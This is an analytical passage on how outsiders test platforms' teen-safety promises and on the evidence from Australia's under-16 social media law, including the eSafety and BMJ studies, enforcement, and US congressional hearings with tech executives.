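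Meta also said that the testers had misunderstood when some tools apply. It said its Hidden Words filter was meant for message requests, not all messages, and Meta's list does describe the filter that way. That answers the criticism based on the test in which an abusive message reached a teenager. But Meta had also promised that Teen Accounts would filter offensive words out of comments, and the testers got abusive comments through.

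The test of the prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment is harder to interpret. Meta told Duffy that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. If the test accounts followed each other, the prompt's failure to appear doesn't prove that the feature is missing. Still, few parents would guess that this exception exists, and classmates who bully each other may well follow each other.

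Meta also argued that some features that seemed to be missing may not have been triggered. The researchers saw no warning screens over sensitive posts, perhaps because no sensitive posts came up. The objection is fair, because a missing warning is weaker evidence of a fault than a forbidden message that gets through. If a warning appears only one time in five when it should, a tester who tries five times will still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist. Using Meta's own example of a hurtful comment was a stronger test, because nobody could say that the comment was too mild.

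Snapchat objected that many findings came from deliberate attempts to get past its protections, which typical users don't make. That matters for estimating how often ordinary teenagers run into trouble, but much less for judging a rule meant to keep out adults who are looking for children, since those adults also act deliberately. And the researchers' adult account didn't have to get past any restriction to find and message a child's account on Snapchat.

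YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed the tools gave them confidence. The study had not tested those accounts, and parents can be confident in a control that blocks nothing, as some V-chip owners were. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed its features were working, but parents would again have to rely on the company's word.

### Testers with a cause

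Béjar told Hendrix that he thought only regulation would make Instagram safer, and that he had recruited the advocacy groups to help bring about that regulation. Their report urges Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, but Edelson's lab did not help write those passages and endorses no legislation. The Heat Initiative supported the 2026 study. TIME describes the group as an advocacy organisation that presses technology companies to change their policies.

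People with a cause may look harder for failures and grade them more harshly, and Fairplay's "more than 80%" suggests that this happened, at least in the publicity. But someone who distrusts the testers can repeat the tests. The Reuters journalist Horwitz did so for some of the 2025 findings and got the same results. He also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had not maintained its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. Engadget reports that the New York Times replicated the 2026 findings. Repeating a test can settle whether a message arrived or a warning appeared, but not whether a working tool with a drawback should be rated yellow or green.

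### Few accounts and changing features

Test accounts work well for checking fixed rules. If Instagram makes every new teenage account private, a few test accounts should be enough to confirm this. Recommendations differ from one user to the next, so a few accounts can show that Instagram sometimes recommends self-harm posts to teenagers, but not how often. Fairplay's report says that it does not estimate how often this happens. The 2025 tests also ran only on iPhones, with accounts that had no real friends and at most a short history.

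Companies change their apps often, so each test result needs a date. A warning about offensive captions did not appear in March 2025 but did in July. Meta told Horwitz that it had since improved its blocking of search terms. Within weeks of the report, it also announced that it would revise Teen Accounts to follow the PG-13 film rating.

Tools can also disappear. Take a Break, the scrolling reminder that few teenagers turned on, was gone from the settings by 2025, although Meta's list still included it. Béjar said when he worked at the company, a team would spend a couple of weeks on a problem, announce a feature and move on. If that is typical, a tool that passes a test this year may well fail it next year, so somebody has to keep testing.

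### Broken features and harmed children

A failed test shows that a protection was missing, but not that a child came to harm. Fairplay's report blurs this distinction when it says that tens or even hundreds of thousands of risky interactions may have taken place while adults could message teenagers. The testers had no data on how many adults had found the gap, so Meta's word "speculative" is fair for that claim. Passing every test also doesn't show that a feature works, since a teenager can ignore a bedtime reminder that appears on time every night.

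Finding out about harm requires asking teenagers or examining the company's records. Fairplay's report recommends large surveys, including one Meta already runs on users' bad experiences, and recommends that Meta publish the results. If Meta published them, outsiders could also check its statement that unwanted contact has fallen.

Complaints are a poor substitute for outside testing, which can find a fault before any child reports it. Fairplay cites estimates from Meta that fewer than 1% of users who have a harmful experience report it, and that only 2% of those who report one get help. By those estimates, Instagram helps at most two in every 10,000 people who have a harmful experience there.

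### What an overseer gains and still needs

Meta told parents what its tool would do, so a legislator who has never used Instagram can watch a recording of a stranger's message arriving in a 13-year-old's account and understand that the promise was false. Edelson calls this a classic consumer-protection issue, and Fairplay wants the US Federal Trade Commission to treat Meta's claims about its tools as deception. A regulator can also collect such evidence without asking the company for data.

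The method works only if the company has promised something definite. Testers could disprove a statement by Meta that "adults cannot start chats with teenagers who don't follow them", but not a vague one such as "we work to reduce unwanted contact". If tests start to cost companies money, their lawyers will probably prefer vague statements, unless the law says what a safety feature must do.

Testers also need access, which means opening accounts under invented birthdays. Stricter age checks could make that harder for them as well as for children, so testers may eventually need legal permission or the company's cooperation.

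Running a test is much easier than designing one. A parent can check whether a new account starts out private, but someone designing a good test of an anti-bullying tool has to know that it may matter whether two accounts follow each other. An overseer can hire someone with that knowledge, but then has to rely on the tester's judgement instead of the company's. This is an improvement as long as the tester has less reason to mislead the overseer than the company does, and a second tester can repeat the work.

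Finally, someone has to act on the result. Edelson's team warned Instagram and Snapchat about the most serious faults before publishing, but could not force the companies to fix them. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* calls for mandatory child-safety testing before a product launches, similar to the testing carmakers face. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, has set up an institute to test AI products for young people, which could at least make testing routine. A regulator with the same skills could do more, because it could fine a company for failing a test and repeat the test a month later.

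## Before-and-after studies of Australia's minimum age for social media

eSafety, the Australian regulator, has enforced the minimum age for social media using its own tests and its power to demand information. The law, in force since 10 December 2025, requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. It does not penalise children or parents.

Before the law, keeping a 12-year-old off Instagram was mostly her parents' job. They had to discover the account, decide it was a bad idea, and get it closed. Now Instagram has to find and close the account, whether or not her parents know about it. The company can see every account and what its owner does there, so the law gives the job to the party that knows most about accounts.

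But the company may not know the child's age, as the mother does. She may not realize that her 12-year-old daughter is on Instagram, and the company may think the account's owner is 16. Companies try to determine users' ages through age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying age. The law also gives the regulator, which knows less than the companies do, the new job of judging whether they are trying hard enough.

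The law covers accounts, not use, so a child may still watch YouTube without logging in. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the law applies to ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It cannot formally declare that a service is covered. Each company has to assess whether the law applies to its own services, and a court would settle any dispute.

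### Accounts fell more than use

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results of a two-year evaluation, which the regulator is running with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. In March and April 2026 it questioned 1,021 of the same families again. The results cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

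| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Just before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used social media (only families where the child had) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

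About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one three months later. Thirteen percent of all the children went from having an account to having none, but most of them kept using a restricted platform without one. Only 3% of all the children had given up both their accounts and the platforms.

The figures for use make the law look weaker than it is, because they count a child who watched even one YouTube video without logging in, which the law allows. After the law, 73.6% of children used YouTube, compared with 34.6% for TikTok, the next most popular platform. The share of children with accounts is a better measure of whether platforms are obeying the law. Use is more relevant to whether children's lives have changed, and about three in five children used social media daily both before and after the law.

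The evaluation has no comparison group, because the law took effect for every Australian child on the same day. Other things changed between the two surveys. The children did more homework in March, which eSafety thinks may only reflect the school calendar, since the first survey ran into the summer holidays. The rise in messaging could have a similar cause, though families in the British trial of household restrictions also reported that screen time moved elsewhere. The evaluation probably understates the law's effect on account holding, because the children were a few months older by the second survey and older children are more likely to have accounts. The law may therefore have reduced account holding by slightly more than ten points.

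Children's sleep, self-esteem and wellbeing did not change, nor did family conflict over technology. eSafety had not expected them to change so soon, particularly with so many accounts still open. Before the law, 44% of the children expected it to have a bad effect on them and 19% expected a good one. Three months into the law, 20% reported a bad effect, 12% a good one, and 65% none.

Children's beliefs about each other changed more than their behaviour. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell by 11 points, although most still thought so. Among parents, the share who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. This could matter in the long run, since some parents let a child join a platform mainly because her friends are on it. One child said the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". eSafety acknowledges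 that publicity about the law may have caused this shift without any action by the platforms. The shift may therefore not last if children notice that their friends are still online.

### Why children still had accounts

Among children who still had an account, 50.2% said the platform had not asked them to verify their age, 37.1% said the account listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Children could choose more than one reason for still having an account.

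Fewer children said they had got round a platform's age check. At most 12% of those who still had accounts reported using any one method, 8.5% said they had opened a new account after losing one, and 10.9% had help from a parent. Most had not needed to evade a check, so these figures give little support to the common idea that teenagers are too clever for any age limit. eSafety makes the same point, which also means that evasion could rise once platforms check more carefully.

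The regulator concludes that children kept their accounts mainly because the platforms implemented the law poorly. Outside academics reviewed the report, but the regulator has an interest in that conclusion because it is preparing to enforce the law against the platforms. The children could also describe only what they saw. Some platforms use software that infers a user's age from behaviour, and a 14-year-old wrongly classified as 17 would never see a question. Children might therefore say "The platform hasn't asked me" whether the company did nothing or checked silently and got it wrong, though a court might treat those two companies very differently.

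### Parents who no longer knew

The rise in parents who didn't know their child was using social media is the most worrying result for anyone who hoped the law would help families, but it is hard to interpret. The percentages cover only parents whose child reported using social media in the past four weeks, about 700 in each survey. Among them, the number who didn't know rose from about 164 to 226.

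eSafety offers three possible explanations. Children may have become less willing to tell their parents, since a parent who had tolerated TikTok might now feel obliged to forbid it. One parent said a child had deleted the apps and then "started to use them again sneakily behind our backs". (This parent had found out, so the survey would not have counted them as unaware.) Parents may also have assumed that the law had worked and stopped asking. Or they may have been unusually alert in late 2025, when the law was constantly in the news, and have since returned to normal.

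A fourth possibility is that children's use became harder to see. About 10% of the children (80 of 803) had lost or closed their accounts but still used a restricted platform. A father who sees that his son's YouTube account is gone may reasonably answer that the boy no longer uses YouTube. These children could account for the whole increase of about 60 unaware parents, but the published results don't show whether their parents were the ones who became unaware.

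Some parents may also have been reluctant to tell the regulator that their child was still on social media, even though parents faced no penalty. Part of the change was a loss of certainty. The share of parents who said their child had "definitely" used social media fell by 15 percentage points, but about a third of that drop was offset by a rise in "I think so", which does not count as unaware.

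Parents knew as much as before about their children's messaging, games and AI chatbots, so they probably hadn't just become less attentive or tired of the survey. The change was probably specific to social media, which fits all of these explanations. The fall in awareness appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Parents of younger children may be the most ready to believe that the law keeps their children off social media, but younger children may also have more reason to hide what they do.

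The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If parents were unusually alert in 2025, nothing has gone wrong. If they now think the platforms are enforcing the age limit, then a child the platforms have missed has nobody watching her, which is worse than before the law. A campaign telling parents that many accounts are still open would be a cheap remedy, but it would do less for a child who is hiding her account because she expects her parents to close it. Asking children whether their parents know about their accounts, and if not why, would help to separate these cases.

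Parents' ignorance also distorts surveys of parents. In January and February 2026, the regulator, eSafety, asked 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds about their children's accounts. Its compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), reports that 49.7% said their child had had an account before the law and 31.3% said the child had one now. That is a fall of 18 percentage points, compared with ten when children answered for themselves. The parents' survey included younger children and relied on memory for the earlier figure, so the two are not strictly comparable. But if a parent wrongly believes an account has gone, the law looks more successful than it is.

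### A second study with a gloomier headline

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) found little evidence that the law had reduced social media use. The researchers questioned 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months afterwards. News reports focused on the finding that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

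| | eSafety | Barnes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Under-16s followed up | 803, aged 10 to 15 | About 310, aged 12 to 15 |
| Recruitment | Survey panels, with quotas to resemble the population | Advertisements, newsletters and research contacts; two-thirds from New South Wales |
| Had their own account after three months | 42% | About 59% |
| Used a restricted platform after three months | 82%, in the past four weeks | 86% of 12- to 13-year-olds and 89% of 14- to 15-year-olds, in the past week |
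| Comparison group | None | Adolescents who had turned 16 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing eSafety's figure for accounts with the BMJ's figure for use. Both found that more than four in five under-16s still used the platforms. The remaining differences are unsurprising, because the BMJ sample left out 10- and 11-year-olds, who are the least likely to have accounts. The BMJ study also recruited partly through advertisements on social media, which may have attracted families who use it a lot.

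The BMJ percentages may be too low because their denominator appears to be everyone originally recruited, including 26 under-16s who dropped out. Without the dropouts, the shares using a restricted platform would be about 93% and 97%, nearly the same as before the law (95% and 98%). The small fall in overall use of these platforms that Barnes and colleagues report may therefore be mostly due to people not answering the second survey.

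Their main analysis compared people just under 16 with people just over 16, to make up for the lack of a comparison group. The two groups should be much alike, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If daily use is much lower in the younger group, the law is probably the reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, can come close to a randomised trial for people near the cutoff, but it needs a lot of them.

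Barnes and colleagues had few participants close to the cutoff age of 16. Many were 12 or 13, and the analysis of daily use compared only 49 adolescents just under 16 with 38 just over. The estimated difference was five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The study therefore could not show whether the law had almost eliminated daily use among 15-year-olds or had no effect.

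Part of the problem was that the team had chosen its sample size to detect a 45-point gap, with daily use at 90% on one side of the 16th birthday and 45% on the other. Few laws change teenagers' habits that much in three months. Sixteen is also an awkward age for this design because Australians can start learning to drive then and some leave school, and either might change how much they use social media.

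The simpler before-and-after figures suggest some effect. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over, a difference of 18 points between the groups. Daily use of the restricted platforms alone fell from 77% to 65% in the younger group and from 89% to 85% in the older group, a difference of only eight points. The researchers did not plan either comparison as a test, and the results differ widely even though the measures are similar, so neither deserves much weight.

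The BMJ study doesn't contradict eSafety's finding that account holding fell by ten percentage points, because it could easily have missed a fall of that size. It does confirm, with simple statistics, that most under-16s were still on the platforms. Roughly six in ten of those still using them had their own account, and no other means of access was used by more than 29% of either age group.

Neither study is conclusive. eSafety scheduled further surveys at six months (June and July 2026), 12 months and 24 months, and Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December 2026. Both studies relied mainly on young people's own reports, although phone screenshots from some of the BMJ study's participants showed a similar pattern. eSafety's evaluation will also track some children's phones directly.

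### What the regulator learned from the platforms

The regulator sent its first compulsory information notices the day after the law took effect. By the end of March it had sent 23 to the ten platforms. The answers showed that the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March.

The total of 4.7 million account closures can be consistent with surveys in which most children kept their accounts, because one child may have several accounts on several platforms, and many of the closed accounts may have been dormant. Closing dormant accounts is still sensible, because a child who loses one account could otherwise switch to a dormant one. eSafety warns against judging a platform by how many accounts it has closed, and that count also doesn't show how many the platform missed.

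The notices gave eSafety information that no parent or outside tester could get, but it came from the companies themselves, so the regulator checked it against other sources. These included its own tests of the platforms, more than 760 submissions from the public, and seven meetings with age-check suppliers and experts. The suppliers could explain how a platform ought to use age checks, which was especially useful to a regulator that hadn't built these systems. They also make money when platforms buy more checks, which gives them a different bias from the platforms'.

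eSafety reported four concerns in March 2026. Some platforms had invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check and raise it. One company explained that some users might have entered the wrong age by mistake. The checks often estimated age from a face, which works well for telling a 10-year-old from a 25-year-old but is much less reliable close to 16. A platform that offered one to thousands of 15-year-olds must have known that many would pass.

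Some platforms also let users repeat an age check more often than the check's suppliers recommend. Most did little to verify age when someone opened an account, relying on the age the person gave and on software that could take months to detect a child.

The remaining concern was that platforms made it hard for parents to report a child's account. A parent who knows the child's age and username has everything the company needs. In eSafety's example, a mother reports her 14-year-old daughter's account, and the platform asks for a lawyer's letter proving that she is the parent. She doesn't want to pay for one, so the account stays open. Some platforms demanded such proof from parents who wanted an account closed, but not from parents vouching that a child was 16. Others had reporting forms that mentioned only under-13s, or left an account open if a moderator saw nothing childish on it.

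A platform has some reason to be careful with reports, since a classmate could make a false one out of spite, but it can act on a report without believing it. Some platforms accept reports from anyone and respond by checking the user's age, which eSafety recommends. Among children who still had accounts, 4.1% said a parent had reported them and the platform had done nothing. That is a small share, but those parents had seen the problem and decided what to do, and then found that the company wouldn't carry out their decision.

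The regulator also considered whether children would stop reporting abuse for fear of losing their accounts. It promised not to tell platforms that a child who complains is under 16. In January and February 2026 it received about as many complaints of cyberbullying and intimate-image abuse involving under-16s' accounts as a year earlier. This suggests that children were still willing to come forward, but it is not evidence that the law had made them safer.

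### Why a child's account doesn't prove a breach

The regulator, eSafety, can easily show that children still have accounts. To win in court, it has to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which it describes as a question about systems and processes. Suppose two platforms each have 50,000 users under 16. If one checks every doubtful account with the best methods available and the other accepts whatever age its users give, only the second has clearly failed to take reasonable steps.

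To tell them apart, the regulator needs to know what each company tried, what else it could have done, how many children those alternatives would have caught, and how many adults they would have locked out. The companies hold most of this evidence. The law doesn't list the steps a company must take, so that each can choose methods to suit its service. This spares the legislature from making technical choices it might get wrong, but eSafety then has to argue about those choices in every case, and a judge has to decide them.

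In March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of the cases by the middle of the year. In June, Australia's government promised to strengthen the law after a steady stream of evidence that it had had little impact, according to *Australia vows to bullet-proof ban on social media for under-16s* (Kaye, 2026). *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reported in August that a Senate committee had since backed a bill to give the regulator more authority and increase the penalties.

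In October the government was planning to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, the companies behind the five platforms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the responsible minister as saying of the regulator's head, "She's now using those powers to prepare her case." Two days later lawyers brought a class action against Meta over alleged harm to Australian children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). That case is separate from enforcement of the minimum age.

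By early November, 11 months after the law took effect, the government was still preparing its own lawsuit. A delay this long isn't surprising when the regulator has to reconstruct the decisions of several large companies, but it weakens the threat of a fine in the meantime.

Reports also differ on the maximum fine. The law sets it at 150,000 penalty units, and the value of a unit changes over time, which probably explains why some sources give A$49.5 million and eSafety's website gives A$54.6 million. The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026) gives A$99 million, twice the lowest figure, perhaps because of the increase the Senate committee supported.

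### The platforms' case

Meta defends itself mainly by citing the amount of work it has done. In a compliance report of 6 December 2026, it said it had barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s since the law began. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) adds that Meta said it was using AI to find more such accounts, had made reporting easier for parents, and was doing more to stop children from signing up again. If so, it has addressed at least two of the problems that eSafety raised in March. But Meta's total, like the 4.7 million figure, doesn't show how many children still have accounts.

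Platforms can also point out that no age check is accurate for people close to 16. A stricter check would catch more 15-year-olds but would also wrongly exclude more 17-year-olds, or require many adults to show identity documents. eSafety had received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost their accounts, but it didn't think the problem was widespread. This suggests platforms could have been stricter without locking out many people entitled to an account.

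Some companies have argued for years that app stores should check ages. Apple now offers apps a signal of a user's age range, but eSafety found that several platforms, including some that had called for app stores to do more, had declined to use it or were still considering it.

Reddit argues that the law is invalid. Australia's High Court heard its challenge on 3 and 4 November 2026, together with one from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both say the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit also raises privacy concerns and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out", as AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge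 airs in court* (2026) reports.

Some parents also oppose the law for reasons unrelated to the platforms' profits. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the Digital Freedom Project's case, told reporters that she was "fiercely afraid" of social media's effects on the young, but she thought the law would leave them not knowing how to deal with the dangers. eSafety disagrees, saying the extra years give children time to develop those skills. A three-month survey can't settle this, because the answer depends on how today's 13-year-olds cope when they join at 16.

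Stephen Lloyd, for the government, told the court that the law was a modest restriction because children could still see some content without an account. On Reddit, for example, eSafety found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds using the site rose from 6.1% to 9.4% after the law, while the share with an account stayed at 3.6%. But the more children can see without an account, the less the law protects them from what they might see. The government's argument is stronger if the main danger comes from what accounts make possible, such as messages from strangers or a feed built around one child's habits.

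Lloyd also said that the law had proven positive effects, which is more than the regulator's own evaluation found at three months. He said it was unclear whether children remained on the platforms because age checks were too weak or because companies had failed to use them properly, according to The Express Tribune. The government will have to answer the same question to win a case against the platforms, because if the technology can't do better, a company that used it well has probably taken reasonable steps. The judges adjourned without setting a date for their ruling.

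### Other countries

Other governments acted before these results were available. Britain announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026, before the BMJ study and eSafety's July evaluation came out. France's National Assembly had already passed a bill for under-15s, and Barnes and colleagues list similar proposals in Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia.

Britain plans to stop platforms from offering their services to under-16s and to impose some restrictions that Australia lacks. If the final rules cover children who use a platform without an account, they will close the largest gap in the Australian law. But platforms might then have to check the age of everyone who visits, including adults who only want to watch a video.

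Some evidence suggests that age checks can work. After Britain required them for pornography sites, visits fell by 30% to 50%, according to research that Barnes and colleagues cite, although some users got round the checks. Part of that fall was probably adults who stayed away rather than prove their age. Teenagers may also try harder to stay on social media, where their friends are.

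## Case reports on legislatures and regulators

People who doubt that legislators can oversee technology usually cite the same few moments. Three come from US congressional hearings in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and another is a Supreme Court justice's remark about the internet. The questioners come across better in the transcripts than in the video clips, but the transcripts also show problems that the clips leave out.

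### "Senator, we run ads"

In April 2018 two Senate committees questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how he could sustain a business model in which users don't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied, and the exchange became a standard example of a legislator who didn't know how Facebook made money.

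Hatch almost certainly knew the answer to his question. According to CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), a transcript of part of the hearing, he had just made fun of people who claimed to be shocked that Facebook and Google share user data with advertisers. He had also said that free websites "extract value in some other way", and that he saw nothing wrong with this if they were open about it. He was probably asking, as lawyers often do, to get the witness to say the answer aloud.

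Senator Orrin Hatch's next question to Mark Zuckerberg was weaker than the one people joked about. He asked which changes in the law would help and which would not, and Zuckerberg recommended simple explanations, user control and room for innovation. Senator Lindsey Graham later asked Zuckerberg to submit some proposed regulations, according to CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018). In economic models of advice, a listener can learn very little from an expert with a large bias, and the senators were asking someone with a lot to lose from regulation to help write it.

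During a break, the CNN reporter Dylan Byers said "we don't have tech literate senators". The presenter, Jake Tapper, answered that Maria Cantwell and Amy Klobuchar had seemed knowledgeable. His colleague Dana Bash said some senators didn't text or use the internet but had staff who did.

### "Will you commit to ending Finsta?"

In September 2021, Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, about finstas. A finsta is a second, secret Instagram account. Davis explained that Facebook doesn't "do" finstas, because the word is teenage slang. Blumenthal then wrongly called Finsta "one of your products or services". GBH's *What Sen. Blumenthal's 'finsta' flub says about Congress' grasp of Big Tech* (2021) describes the mockery that followed, but adds that he mostly seemed to understand the idea.

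He had defined the word correctly almost an hour and a half earlier. In Rev's transcript of the hearing, *Facebook Head of Safety Testimony on Mental Health Effects* (2021), he calls finstas "kid's secret, second accounts" and says that children often use them to avoid their parents' oversight. He also pointed out, when Davis mentioned new supervision tools, that parents can't apply a tool to an account they don't know about, which is a real weakness of parental controls.

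After Davis corrected him, Blumenthal asked, "Will you end that type of account?" The question was sound. Davis said she wasn't sure what he was asking and talked about privacy options. He said that she hadn't answered, then moved on.

Blumenthal's office had also tested Instagram from the outside. Staff opened an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl and followed a few accounts that promoted extreme dieting. Within a day, Blumenthal said, Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders. The test required no more skill than a teenager has, though one account can't show how often this happens.

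Davis told another senator that Facebook was considering Take a Break, a feature that reminds users to pause their scrolling. Few teenagers later turned it on. A senator can ask how many teenagers are likely to use such a feature without knowing anything about software.

### The home WiFi network

TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified to a House committee in March 2023. Fortune's *TikTok's CEO spent 5 hours in the hot seat* (2023) reports that Representative Richard Hudson asked him, "Does TikTok access the home WiFi network?" Chew seemed as confused as Hudson. Any app on a phone connected to WiFi accesses the network in the ordinary sense. It would have been worth asking more precisely whether the app can detect other devices on the same network, such as a laptop or a doorbell camera.

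Representative Buddy Carter asked whether TikTok used the phone's camera to detect which videos made a viewer's pupils dilate, so that it could promote those videos. Congress's official record of the hearing contains no evidence for the idea. Chew first answered a different question, saying that TikTok collects no face data to identify users. He then said that it collects face data only for filters such as cartoon sunglasses. Carter got a more informative answer when he asked how TikTok knew users' ages. TikTok mainly relied on the age that users gave, but it had also developed tools that compared this with the videos they posted publicly.

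### Which questions got answers

The same three hearings included many questions that nobody turned into a joke. Some of the most productive needed no technical knowledge at all.

| Question | Technical knowledge needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Nelson, 2018: did anybody tell the Federal Trade Commission about Cambridge Analytica? | None | No, because Facebook considered the case closed |
| Roger Wicker, 2018: can Facebook track people's browsing after they log off? | Some | Zuckerberg mentioned cookies and promised a fuller answer later |
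| Amy Klobuchar, 2021: did Davis know of Facebook's findings on girls' body image before the press reported them? | None | Yes |
| Tim Walberg, 2023: do employees in Beijing have access to American data? | None | Yes, Chinese engineers have access to global data |
| Debbie Dingell, 2023: did earlier versions of TikTok collect users' precise location? | A little | Yes, in 2020 |
| Jay Obernolte, 2023: will outside reviewers read the code on TikTok's servers as well as in the app? | A lot | Chew would get back to him |

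These are only examples, and many plain questions also went unanswered. When Representative Kathy Castor asked how much TikTok earned from advertising to 13- to 17-year-olds, Chew said he would check with his team.

Obernolte is a software engineer, and his expertise mattered most in judging Chew's offer. Under a plan called Project Texas, engineers at the American software company Oracle would inspect TikTok's code and algorithms for foreign influence. Obernolte pointed out that an attacker could hide harmful code by splitting it among unrelated parts of the program. He also asked how reading the algorithm could rule out foreign influence, since a recommendation system's behaviour depends on how its owners train it. On the first point, Chew replied that outside experts would catch a lot. Obernolte's time ran out before Chew could answer the second. A legislator without this background might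 have found the promised inspection reassuring.

But technical knowledge didn't guarantee good oversight. Representative Bill Johnson, who introduced himself as an information technology professional, declared that TikTok's code was "riddled with backdoors". He based this on a report by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, but acknowledged that the group had not drawn that conclusion. He then asked Chew several times whether he had told his engineers to "change that source code", without saying exactly which change he meant. Johnson did much better when he did something that required no programming knowledge and read out a statement from Citizen Lab's director, who complained that TikTok kept citing the research as if it cleared the company.

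The format of the hearings also worked against the questioners. Each House member had five minutes, so a witness could use up much of the time with a long answer or promise to reply later. The committees therefore did some of their questioning in writing. Facebook (2018) told a senator that the committees had sent it more than 2,000 written questions after Zuckerberg's two days of testimony. It sent her its answers in late June, 11 weeks after the hearing.

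A clumsy question is therefore weak evidence that oversight has failed. It may show that a legislator doesn't use an app, but the committees in these cases still extracted important admissions. Congress failed more clearly at deciding what to do next. Senators discussed a federal privacy law with Zuckerberg in 2018, and five years later members of the TikTok committee were still saying Congress needed to pass one. They agreed on the problem, so understanding WiFi better would probably not have helped them pass the law.

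### "Not like the nine greatest experts"

In February 2023, the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned whether Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covers YouTube's recommendations. Justice Elena Kagan said of the Court, "We really don't know about these things," and added that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet".

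The audience laughed at Justice Kagan's remark, but she was making an argument about who should decide. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that she had just asked the plaintiffs' lawyer to distinguish YouTube's recommendations from a ranked news feed and from a search engine. He conceded that under his theory even a search engine could be liable for how it ranks results. The exchange showed how much of the internet a ruling might affect. Kagan asked why the technology industry should get "a pass" when other industries have to pay for the harm they do, but thought that such a large change might be for Congress to make. Justice Brett Kavanaugh likewise said that the Court was not equipped to weigh the economic consequences.

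Congress understands the internet no better than the Supreme Court does, but it can hold hearings, commission studies and amend a law that turns out badly, while the Court has to work with the briefs in front of it. In May 2023 the justices disposed of Gonzalez v. Google without ruling on Section 230. It can be sensible for a body that recognises its own ignorance to leave a decision to another, so long as the other body can acquire the knowledge.

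### Congress closes its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and kept it for 23 years. Legislators wanted the office because they depended on people with a stake in the outcome for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the testimony of the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. Representative George Miller said that members had to take a great deal on faith.

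The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was meant to tell Congress early on what good and harm a new technology might do. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Many readers found them balanced and authoritative, but critics said they took too long for the pace of lawmaking, cost too much or showed bias. The critics' central argument in the end was that other bodies did the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions on all subjects, could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Congress, which was also trying to shrink the government, withdrew the funding. The office closed on 29 September 1995 with a full-time staff of 143, according to an OTA notice (1996).

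For a long time the replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was much smaller. From 2002 Congress directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to do some technology assessments, and by 2019 it had produced 16, about one a year. The OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, but many were shorter papers, so the comparison exaggerates the drop.

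In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. The team has since grown to more than 100 full-time staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the agency had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 alone. The explainers and consultations address the old complaint about slowness by helping legislators who can't wait two years for a report.

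Rebuilding most of the capacity that Congress cut in one budget took nearly 25 years, and the new team isn't secure either. GAO says its 2027 budget request would support 3,210 full-time staff across the agency, 10.2% fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year. That figure doesn't show what will happen to the technology team, and GAO lists emerging technology among its priorities.

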